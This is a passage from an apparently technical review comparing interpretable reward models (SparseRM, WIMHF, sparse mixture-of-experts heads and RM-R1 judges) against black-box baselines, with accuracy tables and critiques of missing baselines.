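However, random directions are on average only 2.2 points worse than the selected ones. A few hundred random projections of 3,584 activations preserve much of their information, so a flexible head can do well without any readable input. Selecting directions improves accuracy, most clearly on truthfulness, but most of SparseRM's accuracy comes from the backbone's activations and doesn't depend on which directions the head uses.

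SparseRM's sparse features perform about as poorly as random directions. SparseRM matches the black-box version only after replacing the feature strengths, the most readable numbers available, with projections.

### Filtering training pairs

Liu and colleagues also used SparseRM to clean training data. They asked a language model to write one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, and discarded the pair if SparseRM gave the supposedly incorrect answer the higher score. They then trained the language model on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones without a separate reinforcement learning step. They ran five rounds and reported the best one.

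| Filter | Safety, 2B | Red-teaming, 2B | Safety, 9B | Red-teaming, 9B | Truthfulness, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 61.8 | 78.1 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| Standard reward model | 77.9 | 65.2 | 78.7 | 59.3 | 62.5 |
| GRAM | 79.0 | 65.8 | 79.3 | 60.7 | 64.7 |
| DenseRM | – | – | 78.7 | 59.5 | 64.9 |
| SparseRM | 79.5 | 67.0 | 79.9 | 60.4 | 65.2 |

Filtering with SparseRM raises the safety score of the 2-billion-parameter model by 6.1 points, but that of the 9-billion-parameter model by only 1.8. The safety and red-teaming scores are the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model gives the better response a higher probability. They don't measure how safe the model's own answers are.

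SparseRM filters slightly better than DenseRM even though it is no more accurate on the original test pairs. The team attributes this to sparse directions being less affected by the differences between the language model's answers and the training pairs. They show that generated and original responses look more alike in SparseRM's 256 projections than in the full activations. This is weak evidence, because a representation can make texts look alike by leaving out differences between them.

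The advantages over DenseRM are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 points. With 1,000 test pairs, each safety figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so these gaps could be due to chance. The team also didn't run the filtering test with random directions, which would be the most informative missing baseline. If random directions filtered as well as the selected ones, the benefit would come from giving the head fewer inputs rather than from sparse features.

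### WIMHF: 32 features for a whole dataset

SparseRM's features describe what a language model represents. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features of the preference data instead. Their method, WIMHF, is meant to show what a reward model would learn from a dataset before anyone trains one on it.

WIMHF first uses a small OpenAI model to turn each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. It then subtracts one response's embedding from the other's and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has only 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair. A feature's value is positive when the first response has more of some quality and negative when the second does. WIMHF needs far fewer features than SARM because two answers to the same prompt tend to differ in a fairly small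 number of ways. Using 128 features didn't improve predictions, and more of the features were redundant.

GPT-5 then reads five pairs with high values for a feature and describes the difference between the responses. To check the description, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better. The team keeps the feature if these marks correlate with the feature's values more strongly than chance would explain.

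Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the annotators' choices:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bz + gℓ))).

P is the probability that the annotator prefers the first response, z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and a, b and g are fitted numbers. Including ℓ separates, for example, a preference for bulleted lists from a preference for long answers. The team reports each effect as a change in win rate at equal length, where win rate is the predicted chance of being chosen. These effects are correlations, so they don't prove that annotators were reacting to the feature.

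### How much the features recover

Movva and colleagues measured prediction with AUC, the probability that a randomly picked positive example gets a higher predicted value than a randomly picked negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and code, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. They compared the features with a black-box model, a fine-tuned reward model with 3 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of the black-box model's improvement over guessing that the 32 features recover.

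| Dataset | Reward model | Full embeddings | 32 features | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena, votes on a public chatbot site | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM, conversations about contested topics | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment, responses written to vary in values | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit, upvotes on comments | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
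| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and safety data | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average share is 67%. Replacing the reward model with a logistic regression on full embeddings lowers the average AUC from 0.766 to 0.703. Replacing the embeddings with 32 sparse autoencoder features lowers it further, to 0.672. About two-thirds of the loss therefore comes from the first step and is unrelated to sparsity, because the embeddings miss information that a fine-tuned language model can pick up.

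WIMHF does worst on HH-RLHF, where the right response often depends on the prompt. For example, refusing is good when someone asks for help with a crime but bad when they ask for a recipe. WIMHF can't account for this difference because it gives each feature one weight for the whole dataset and its embeddings leave out the prompt. Adding terms for how the prompt and response relate raised the AUC of the full embeddings on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, so ignoring the prompt explains some of the gap but probably not most of it.

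The team also tested simpler ways to get 32 numbers from the embeddings. GPT-5's descriptions passed the check for an average of 19.6 of the 32 sparse features. The average was 12.7 for the 32 most variable embedding entries and 4.9 for the top 32 principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. This is good evidence that sparsity makes the features easier to describe. The descriptions are still rough, since the correlation between a feature's values and the marks based on its description averages 0.33.

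Movva and colleagues don't report how well those simpler sets of 32 numbers predict preferences, so their accuracy results lack that baseline. If 32 principal components reached an AUC of 0.69, sparsity would account for about 0.02 of the lost AUC, and using only 32 numbers would account for the rest. Wang and colleagues later measured WIMHF's accuracy at 60.4% on another dataset, well below that of the mixture of experts they were testing.

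### What the features reveal about the datasets

On LMArena, a response that refuses a request has a predicted win rate 31 points lower than one that doesn't. Many of these refusals were correct, but voters chose the unsafe alternative. Formatting with headings, lists and bold text raises the win rate by 19 points.

In Community Alignment, an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowers it by 34 points. The team read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on this data could learn to penalise the topic even when a user asks about it.

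Some preferences reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes help on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF, and an informal tone helps on LMArena but hurts in PRISM. Developers often combine such datasets, as the ArmoRM team did with HH-RLHF and a collection of Reddit preferences. A single score then averages over the conflicting preferences.

To test whether the refusal feature was useful, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the most extreme values of that feature and retrained a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Its score on RewardBench 2's Safety category rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and its other scores barely changed. As with SARM's edited safety feature, the test can't show whether the model also started to favour refusals of harmless requests, but Movva and colleagues did measure a gain in accuracy.

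The features also partly match the reasons people give. Annotators had explained their choices in writing for 5,000 pairs in Community Alignment. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. The features also showed where annotators disagreed. Most preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

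### Four hand-built features on HH-RLHF

Oprea and Bâra used four features that need no autoencoder: the response's length, its toxicity score, whether it is a refusal, and its similarity in meaning to the prompt. They added these to ten existing language models and trained each one on HH-RLHF's preference pairs. The score is a weighted sum of the model's activations and the four features, plus terms that let the features interact with the activations. People can interpret the four features, but most of the input to the score still comes from the language model.

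The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Parameters | AUC, text only | AUC with features | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy with features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa | 435 million | 0.74 | 0.84 | 72% | 83% |
| Starling | 7 billion | 0.69 | 0.78 | 70% | 79% |
| OpenAssistant's Pythia | 6.9 billion | 0.67 | 0.77 | 69% | 78% |
| GPT-2, helpfulness version | 774 million | 0.62 | 0.69 | 64% | 71% |
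| Pythia, small | 70 million | 0.58 | 0.66 | 60% | 68% |

Pairwise accuracy rose by 7 to 11 points for all ten models. The best model, both with and without the features, is much smaller than Starling. It is the DeBERTa model that scored below chance on RewardBench's Reasoning pairs, so its success here is weak evidence of how well it would do on other kinds of data.

An improvement of this size from four simple numbers is surprising, especially since they differ little between chosen and rejected responses. Chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The refusal indicator is positive for 72–73% of both groups. Similarity to the prompt has almost the same distribution in both, and nearly all responses have a toxicity score close to zero. Yet in the DeBERTa model, adding similarity alone raises the AUC from 0.74 to 0.79, and adding the refusal indicator alone raises it to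 0.76.

The four features seem to overlap more than they depend on each other. Adding length alone gains 0.03, toxicity 0.06, refusal 0.02 and similarity 0.05. These gains sum to 0.16, but adding all four features together gains 0.10. Oprea and Bâra's explanation is that features with weak individual effects can be informative in combination. That is possible, since a refusal might count for a response on one prompt and against it on another.

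The refusal rate of nearly three-quarters is also hard to believe. WIMHF found that only about 23% of the HH-RLHF pairs it analysed differ in whether a response expresses uncertainty or deflects, and nothing suggests that refusals are so common in the dataset. The indicator may have counted common phrases as refusals, or the plots may cover whole conversations instead of final replies. The second explanation wouldn't account for the small length gap, because the text shared by both sides cancels out when their lengths are subtracted.

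A predictor that used only the four features would help to settle this, but Oprea and Bâra don't report one. A score of 0.52 would mean that the features have to work through interactions with the text, while 0.70 would mean that the plots are misleading. Shuffling the features between responses and retraining would also show how much of the gain comes from the extra trained weights.

The paper's explanations of individual scores mostly concern words, not the four features. In one pair, a user says that getting drunk feels good. In the chosen reply, the assistant suggests deep breaths and mindfulness, and in the rejected one it says it is glad that the user is enjoying it. A standard attribution method gives the word "alcohol" a contribution of +0.72 in the chosen reply and +0.14 in the rejected one. This shows that a word's contribution depends on context, but not how much toxicity or length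 affected the result.

### Do sparse features beat plain probes?

SparseRM and WIMHF both assume that sparse features are a good basis for prediction. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption more broadly with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations to detect some property of the text. They compared probes on sparse features with probes on ordinary activations across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

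Their setup closely resembles SparseRM's. They used Gemma-2-9B and the same public family of autoencoders, and they selected up to 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They then tested whether adding sparse probes to a set of five standard methods improved performance when the best method for each task was chosen on validation data. On average, performance fell slightly. Sparse probes also brought no overall benefit when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

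They did even worse when the test data differed from the training data, which is where the SparseRM team expects sparse features to help. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. Readable features therefore don't automatically carry over to new data. SparseRM's filtering result may still hold, because SparseRM uses projections, which can register a concept even when the sparse feature is inactive.

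Sparse probes can look better than they are when compared with weak baselines. When Kantamneni and colleagues let sparse probes use the whole text but limited the baselines to the last token, the sparse probes won on 19.6% of the datasets. That fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole text. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in their review of 138 papers, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, that some positive results for sparse classifiers came from comparisons with only last-token baselines, though the papers also differ in other ways.

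The tasks might be the problem, since nobody knows which concepts a real language model uses. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by using artificial activations whose true features are known. Plain probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88.

Random baselines raise a further doubt. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting point. These scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones, and 0.87 against 0.90 on a standard test of how well descriptions fit the features. SparseRM's small lead over random directions fits this pattern. The comparison with principal components doesn't rule out a similar result for WIMHF,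 because Movva and colleagues didn't test an autoencoder with random parts.

Plain probes also have weaknesses. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), they fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when the network represents more concepts than it has activations. The paper proposes keeping sparse features but working them out separately for each input, because the autoencoder's quick one-step encoding may be the problem. None of the reward models discussed here does this.

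For a developer who only wants accurate scores, the evidence favours a plain head on the activations. But Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a reusable set of features can help someone find out what is in a dataset, even if it predicts no better. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed through a sparse feature that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabelled, though they later found that an ordinary probe could flag the same sentences without it.

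WIMHF makes a stronger case because it separates several influences. On LMArena, a plain regression on the embeddings predicts votes slightly better than the 32 features, with an AUC of 0.712 against 0.700. But the regression combines formatting, refusals and everything else into one direction, which would have made it much harder to pick out the 1,000 refusal labels to reverse.

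## Sparse mixtures of experts: a comparison with model and data held fixed

SparseRM lost at most 0.3 points to a black-box head on the same frozen network, but only on three narrow tasks with about 1,000 training pairs each. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Reward Models Learn Interpretable and Specialized Experts*, made the same kind of comparison on broad preference data, with 36,000 training pairs from each of two large collections. They trained opaque heads and a readable mixture of experts on one frozen backbone. Of all the cases here, this comes closest to a direct measurement of the accuracy cost of transparency. (The paper came out in June 2026, and its October revision has the title *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*.)

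The readable model's measured score ranges from slightly above the black box's to 4.3 points below it, depending on the dataset and the black box used for comparison.

### Four heads on one backbone

The backbone, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, is a finished reward model with 3 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained four kinds of head on its activations:

- The single head is an ordinary reward head.
- The ordinary mixture has several such heads as experts, plus a router.
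- MiCRo has the same parts, but its training encourages the router to spread the weight evenly. It comes from *MiCRo* (2025), a project on personalised preferences.
- The sparse mixture is the ordinary mixture trained with three added penalties.

The router is a small network with 128 hidden units that takes the backbone's activations for the prompt as input. It has about 390,000 weights, about 25 times as many as five experts combined, so only its output is readable, as with ArmoRM's gate. Unlike ArmoRM's scores, the experts are unnamed at the start, and training requires only preference pairs.

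Write dₖ for expert k's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this gap into the expert's own probability, Pₖ, and training minimises

loss = −log(w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w_K P_K),

where the w's are the router's weights. This differs slightly from how the finished model ranks responses. Suppose two experts have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and gaps of 1 and −5 (made-up figures). Their probabilities are 73% and under 1%, so the weighted probability is 59% in favour of the chosen response. But the final reward averages scores, and 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so the rejected response wins. An expert that is very confident and wrong can overturn a verdict while adding little to the loss. The single head doesn't have this problem, which may be one reason why mixtures sometimes do worse.

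### Three penalties

The first penalty makes routing sparse. For each prompt, it measures how evenly the router spreads its weight:

S = −(w₁ log w₁ + … + w_K log w_K) / log K.

S is 1 when all experts get the same weight and 0 when one expert gets all the weight. For the garlic question, with weights of 0.877 and 0.123 on two of five experts, S is about 0.23.

A router could bring S to zero by sending every prompt to the same expert. To prevent this, the second penalty applies the same formula to the average weights over a batch of prompts, giving a quantity B, and rewards evenness. Together, the two penalties are meant to make the router send each prompt to few experts while using all of them across the batch.

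The third penalty pushes the experts apart. It takes each pair of experts, computes the correlation between their gaps over a batch, squares it and averages the results:

D = average of corr(dᵢ, dⱼ)² over all pairs of experts.

Two experts that always agree add 1 to this average, and two unrelated ones add roughly 0. The full objective is

total = loss + 0.5 S − 0.5 B + 2 D.

For preference-700K, a mixture of public preference datasets, the team raised the weight on B to 1 and used 20 experts instead of five.

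### What the readable version costs

The table shows pairwise accuracy for each head. The last two columns show how much accuracy the sparse mixture loses relative to each black box, with a minus sign for a gain.

| Training and test data | Single head | Ordinary mixture | Sparse mixture | Loss to single head | Loss to ordinary mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit preferences (SHP) | 70.7 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
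| preference-700K | 83.5 | 84.8 | 83.8 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| preference-700K, 8-billion-parameter backbone | 82.0 | 82.6 | 82.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| LMArena | 64.6 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 4.3 | 0.9 |

Both comparisons are fair, but they serve different purposes. The ordinary mixture has the same parts as the sparse one, so the last column isolates the effect of the penalties that make the experts readable. The single head is what most developers would use if they didn't care about readability. On Reddit preferences, the sparse mixture seems to perform only slightly worse than the single head but noticeably worse than the ordinary mixture. On preference-700K, it performs better than one of these black boxes and worse than the other.

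On LMArena, most of the loss comes from replacing the single head with an ordinary mixture, which lowers the score by 3.5 points. Adding the penalties lowers it by another 0.9. MiCRo also scores only 60.2 there, so every mixture does poorly. The 3.5-point loss should not be attributed to transparency, because an ordinary mixture's router gives all experts nearly the same weight and so isn't readable. A developer who wants readable routing on this data would still lose the full 4.3 points. Some of the loss may be avoidable, because the team deliberately reused its settings from the other experiments and did not tune them for LMArena.

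The smaller differences are uncertain. The Reddit test has 1,497 pairs, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.2 points, and results also vary between training runs. The June version of the paper lists the three Reddit figures as 70.5, 71.9 and 69.6. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, reports that a sparse mixture with 20 experts averaged 70.4% on Reddit over five random seeds, but the same design reached 72.7% in its test of different expert counts. The five-seed average on preference-700K is 84.4%, which would reduce the accuracy lost to the penalties there from 1.0 point to about 0.4.

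### Most of the cost comes from making experts differ

Wang and colleagues trained the Reddit model once with each of 27 combinations of penalty strengths. Five of these combinations show what each penalty does. The team assigned each expert a category. Purity is the share of an expert's 50 highest-weighted test prompts that belong to its category. Specialisation is the expert's accuracy on that category minus the average accuracy of all experts on it.

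| Penalties | Accuracy | Evenness of routing (S) | Correlation between experts | Purity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 74.4 | −1.0 |
| Sparsity only | 70.2 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 54.8 | −0.6 |
| Balance only | 71.2 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 43.2 | −0.3 |
| Sparsity and balance | 71.4 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 43.2 | 0.1 |
| All three | 69.6 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 85.6 | 5.8 |

When training encourages only sparsity and balance, the router sends each prompt to about one expert and uses all of the experts, with no visible loss of accuracy. But the experts remain near copies of one another, so the choice of expert hardly matters. Adding the diversity penalty makes the experts specialize and lowers accuracy by 1.8 points.

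The other settings fit this pattern. In ten of the 27, the router both made clear choices and used all its experts. Accuracy averages 71.1% for the four of these without the diversity penalty and 68.3% for the six with it. The setting the team chose for its main experiments has the highest accuracy, purity and specialisation of those six. The least accurate of the six reaches 66.2%, so a developer applying the method to new data could easily lose more accuracy than the headline figures suggest before finding good settings.

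It makes sense that forcing experts to disagree would reduce accuracy, because most good answers are good for overlapping reasons, and two experts that both identify them will correlate. Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, that the router doesn't always pick the best expert. On academic questions, for example, the expert with the most weight is right 65.8% of the time, while another with less weight is right 69.5%. Their breakdown by category can't show how much this matters, because the differences from the single head average about −4 points across categories, while the overall difference is −0.9.

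### Do the experts match their labels?

The team grouped 16 Reddit forums into academic, professional, cooking and fiction questions, and didn't show the model these labels. The sparse mixture found all four categories with a purity of 85.6%, while the ordinary mixture found two with a purity of 48.4%. If questions were routed arbitrarily, an expert labelled academic would have a purity of about 41%, because academic questions make up 41% of the test set.

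Purity is a weak test by itself because it depends only on which prompts get the most weight, however small the differences in weight are. The model without penalties has a purity of 74.4% in the table above, although its routing is almost even. The highest purity, 92.0%, belongs to a model that sends nearly every prompt to one expert.

Specialisation is better evidence because it is based on the experts' predictions. The cooking expert gets 68.4% of the cooking pairs right, compared with 60.2% for the average expert. But that average includes experts that the diversity penalty has made worse outside their own fields. The cooking expert, for example, gets 46.3% of the fiction pairs right, which is below chance. Specialisation can therefore rise without any expert getting better at its own subject.

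Preference-700K had no categories to recover. For each expert, a language model read the 20 prompts that gave that expert the most weight and described what the prompts had in common. A second model judged whether each of 200 test prompts fitted the description. Description fidelity is the correlation between those judgments and the routing weights.

| Head | Description fidelity | Specialisation |
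|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture | 0.38 | 15.1 |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.29 | 0.1 |
| MiCRo | 0.15 | 0.0 |

The expert described as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" is 32 points more accurate than the average expert on its own prompts. Other descriptions are less useful. Three of the 20 experts handle harmful requests and have almost the same description, and the routing weights of two of them have a correlation of 0.96. The description of another expert, about software engineering advice, has a fidelity of −0.19, so that expert tends to get less weight on prompts that fit its description. With an average fidelity of 0.38, the descriptions show roughly what many experts are for, but they aren't accurate enough to predict where a given prompt will go.

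Five people with degrees in computer science or linguistics also rated five experts from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the sparse mixture the highest ratings for how well its prompts belonged together and for how well the description fitted. Only the first advantage was statistically significant.

These descriptions cover only an expert's prompts, so they don't explain its verdicts. In their follow-up, Wang and colleagues instead describe each expert from the response pairs where it has the most influence, which they measure as

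influence = wₖ × |dₖ|.

They apply the three penalties to this quantity as well. The resulting descriptions, such as "Legal advice questions answered with statute citations and actionable steps," mention both prompts and responses. Over five seeds, this version scores 83.6% on preference-700K and 68.6% on Reddit, 0.9 and 1.8 points below the sparse mixture with readable routing. More informative labels may therefore lower accuracy slightly further, though the Reddit gap is no larger than the differences between some individual runs.

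The follow-up also shows that specialisation depends on the number of experts. On Reddit, it falls from 5.1 points with five experts to 2.8 with ten and about zero with 20. With 20, each expert presumably has too few examples to specialise.

### Changing the weights by hand

If an expert is responsible for some quality, giving it more weight should shift verdicts towards responses with that quality. Wang and colleagues tested this on Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a dataset in which the better response depends on the criterion. For example, one response might be clearer and the other more creative.

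The researchers trained a mixture of ten experts with the criterion written into each prompt, then tested it with the criterion removed. For each criterion, they picked the expert whose 100 highest-weighted prompts contained that criterion most often, and set that expert's weight to 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They counted how many wrong verdicts this corrected and how many right ones it made wrong.

The sparse mixture corrected more wrong verdicts than any baseline, by 4.2 points on average. When the chosen expert had all the weight, it corrected over 60% of them. An expert that judged at random would correct about half of the wrong verdicts, but it would also reverse about half of the right ones, and Wang and colleagues report that their method reversed few of those. Randomly chosen experts also changed many verdicts, though they corrected fewer. The labels therefore carry some information about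 what an expert does, but part of the effect comes from having experts that disagree.

### SARM and WIMHF on the same dataset

Wang and colleagues also trained two models with sparse features on preference-700K. SARM got 75.7% of the test pairs right and WIMHF 60.4%, about 8 and 23 points below the single head's 83.5%. These gaps don't show how much transparency itself reduces accuracy, because the rerun models differ from the single head in too many other ways.

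For SARM, the group followed the official code and reports one run. It trained on its own 36,000 pairs, less than half as many as SARM's developers used. The starting point matters more, because *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* builds SARM from a general language model rather than a finished reward model. If the rerun kept to this recipe, SARM had to learn people's preferences from 36,000 pairs, while the single head and the mixtures used a backbone that had already learned to judge responses. The training pairs were the same, but the networks probably weren't equally prepared. Like SARM's original tests, the rerun also lacks a control with an ordinary head on the same half-network.

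The WIMHF rerun has a different problem. Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers before using WIMHF. Preference-700K contains many such questions, judging by the sparse mixture's experts for mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. If the rerun included them, it tested WIMHF on a task that its text embeddings handle badly. If the rerun excluded them, WIMHF's 60.4% comes from a different set of pairs than the single head's 83.5%. According to the follow-up, WIMHF had its own training and test splits, so the pairs differ to some extent in either case.

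On Reddit, the WIMHF rerun looks faithful to the original. It got 65.5% accuracy. Movva and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.717, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 66% if the predictions for the two outcomes follow bell curves of equal width. SARM got 62.7% and the sparse mixture 70.4%. WIMHF therefore beats SARM on Reddit but trails it by 15 points on the other dataset, which is another reason not to rank the methods by a single result.

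### Adapting to a new preference from 50 examples

Wang and colleagues argue that distinct experts are useful for more than explanation, because they are easier to recombine when someone's preferences differ from the average. They adapted the models trained on preference-700K using 50 pairs judged by one RPR criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour. They kept the experts frozen and updated only the router, using a procedure called Hedge that shifts weight towards experts with fewer errors.

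The main opaque model in the comparison was HyRe, an ensemble of 20 reward models whose weights can also adapt. The table gives average accuracy over seven criteria, before and after adaptation, for models trained on two datasets.

| Model | preference-700K, before | After | LMArena, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture | 46.3 | 72.1 | 57.4 | 79.2 |
| SARM | 48.8 | 64.1 | – | – |
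| Ordinary mixture | 43.9 | 53.5 | 62.3 | 78.7 |
| MiCRo | 43.9 | 53.3 | 61.2 | 76.4 |
| HyRe | 43.5 | 49.5 | 63.0 | 80.0 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 42.2 | 42.9 | – | – |

With preference-700K, the sparse mixture gains 25.8 points and scores well above everything else. Five examples produce a gain of about 14 points, and the benefit levels off at around 100 examples.

The arithmetic of mixtures explains much of this. Routing weights can't be negative, so if every expert scores the same response higher, the mixture will too, whatever the weights. The experts in the ordinary mixture mostly agree, but the diversity penalty creates experts that disagree, and some of them will favour the response that a typical reward model rejects. This helps most where the starting model is worse than chance. Adaptation raises the sparse mixture's agreement with the humour criterion from 30% to 81%. On factual accuracy,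 where it starts at 79%, it gains 4.7 points.

Reversing some of the single head's preferences would be much simpler than adapting the sparse mixture, and would do about as well on this test. The single head scores below 50% on five of the seven criteria, so on those it prefers the wrong response more often than the right one. Reversing its preferences on those five would give an average of 72.6%, slightly more than the adapted sparse mixture's 72.1%. Fifty examples would usually be enough to tell which criteria to reverse. The published comparison doesn't include this baseline, because it leaves the single head unadapted. With the 8-billion-parameter backbone, however, adaptation raises the sparse mixture from 44.1% to 80.2%, while reversal would give only 75.3%.

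The LMArena results also weaken the case that readability helps adaptation. The sparse mixture still gains the most, but it starts lowest, and HyRe finishes 0.8 points ahead without any readable parts. The ordinary mixture finishes only 0.5 points behind. HyRe raised its accuracy on the factual criterion from 39% to 80%, so an opaque ensemble can reverse a preference if some of its members already tend to score responses the desired way.

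Readable scores don't guarantee adaptability either. ArmoRM has 19 named qualities but gained only 0.6 points. Its accuracy didn't change on five of the seven criteria, which suggests that the procedure barely changed its weights. ArmoRM's scores differ very little from one response to another, so update settings that suit the other models may be too weak for it.

The team could separate the two explanations by adapting a mixture trained with the diversity penalty but without sparse routing. In the Reddit experiments, such a mixture had fairly distinct experts (correlation 0.13) but a purity of only 49%. If it adapted as well as the mixture with sparse routing, then disagreement among experts would be what helps adaptation, and readable routing would be a separate benefit.

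### Personalising for people

Besides the RPR criteria, which do not represent individual people, Wang and colleagues tested five simulated users, each defined as a different blend of ten reward models. After 50 examples, the sparse mixture rose from 91.6% to 94.1%, while the ordinary mixture fell from 93.5% to 92.7%. HyRe finished at 93.7%, and the unadapted single head had 92.4%, so the methods differ little when users mostly agree with the majority.

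The team then trained a language model using two adapted reward models, one for creativity and one for scientific rigour. A judge model compared its answers with those from a language model trained on the unadapted reward. On 200 prompts, the personalised version won 53.0% to 45.5% on creativity and 52.0% to 44.5% on rigour. Each lead is 15 answers, about one standard error, and could easily be due to chance.

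Readable weights let someone inspect what adaptation changed. When the team adapted the mixture to factual accuracy, the expert that gained the most weight was the one for summarising a text or extracting information from it, which seems sensible. For innovativeness, it was an expert on questions with a false or absurd premise. Someone could explain that result afterwards, but probably wouldn't have predicted it.

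Movva and colleagues use readability more directly. In Community Alignment, annotators' preferences for paragraphs or lists vary almost twice as much as their preferences on any other feature examined. Movva and colleagues fitted a separate weight for this feature for each annotator, using up to 16 of that annotator's conversations, and kept all other weights the same for everyone. AUC on the annotator's remaining conversations rose by at most 1.1%. With only a few examples, the gains were larger when the conversations chosen were those whose two responses differed most in format.

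That is a small improvement, and Movva and colleagues accept that black-box methods might achieve more. But their method can adapt to a person's taste in formatting without also learning to reward agreement with that person's politics. A developer can't limit a black-box model this way by choosing which weights to change, because no single weight represents formatting alone.

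## R3, RM-R1 and OpenAI's rubric search: criteria stated in words

The descriptions of a mixture's experts show which questions each expert handles, but not why one answer scored higher than another. Generative judges write out their reasons. RM-R1 and R3, two families of such judges from 2025, range from 4 to 32 billion parameters. On RM-Bench, their best models score over ten points higher than reward models with 70 and 340 billion parameters that give no written reasons. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI kept their opaque reward models and searched for written rubrics that would reproduce the models' choices.

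### How RM-R1 learns to judge

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 language models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters in two stages. In the first, the models learned to imitate judgments by stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote judgments for nearly 9,000 preference pairs, and about a quarter of the judgments picked the wrong response. The team showed OpenAI's o3 each of these faulty judgments with the correct verdict, and had it write a new judgment that reached that verdict.

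The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 64,000 pairs. The model writes seven judgments per pair and gets +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one, regardless of the reasons it gives.

RM-R1 receives a prompt and two responses, and its instructions are to first classify the task as chat or reasoning. For a chat task, it writes a rubric with percentage weights, justifies them, and compares the responses, quoting from them as evidence. For a reasoning task, such as maths or code, it solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its solution. The output ends with its choice, A or B.

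The team built a second series on DeepSeek's reasoning models. These models already write long chains of reasoning, so the team skipped the imitation stage. Their instructions are shorter and don't require a rubric.

Most of the training pairs come from Skywork's 2024 collection, but Chen and colleagues left out about 30% of it. In one of the collection's sources, the rejected responses always contained a formatting marker that the chosen ones lacked, so a model could identify the chosen response just by checking for the marker. SARM's training set of about 80,000 pairs seems to include the pairs from that source.

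Rubrics contribute less to RM-R1's accuracy than its design suggests. The plain 32-billion-parameter model scores 85.8 on RewardBench, and reinforcement learning alone raises this to 89.5. Asking for a rubric adds 0.6 points, sorting the tasks adds 0.7 and the imitation stage adds 0.6, each about one standard error.

### A judgment about sickle-cell disease

One of the team's examples is a request for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Response A lists eleven symptoms without comment. Response B explains the disease, describes seven symptoms and suggests seeing a healthcare provider. The 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 weights accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%, with the justification that correct information is crucial in medicine. Its evaluation describes some of A's items, including skin lesions and vision loss, as not typical of the disease,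 and it picks B, which matches the label. A version without the imitation stage gives relevance the most weight and picks A for its wide range of symptoms.

A reader can dispute the reasoning in this judgment, which a bare score would not allow, and parts of it are weak. Eye damage is a well-known complication of sickle-cell disease. Response A also includes jaundice and swollen hands and feet, two classic signs missing from Response B, and RM-R1's judgment doesn't mention their absence.

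The weights in RM-R1, such as "40%", are part of the text, and their effect on the verdict is unknown. RM-R1 never scores the responses on each criterion, so a reader can't recompute the verdict as a weighted sum. In ArmoRM, by contrast, changing a weight changes the reward by a known amount.

### R3 takes the rubric as input

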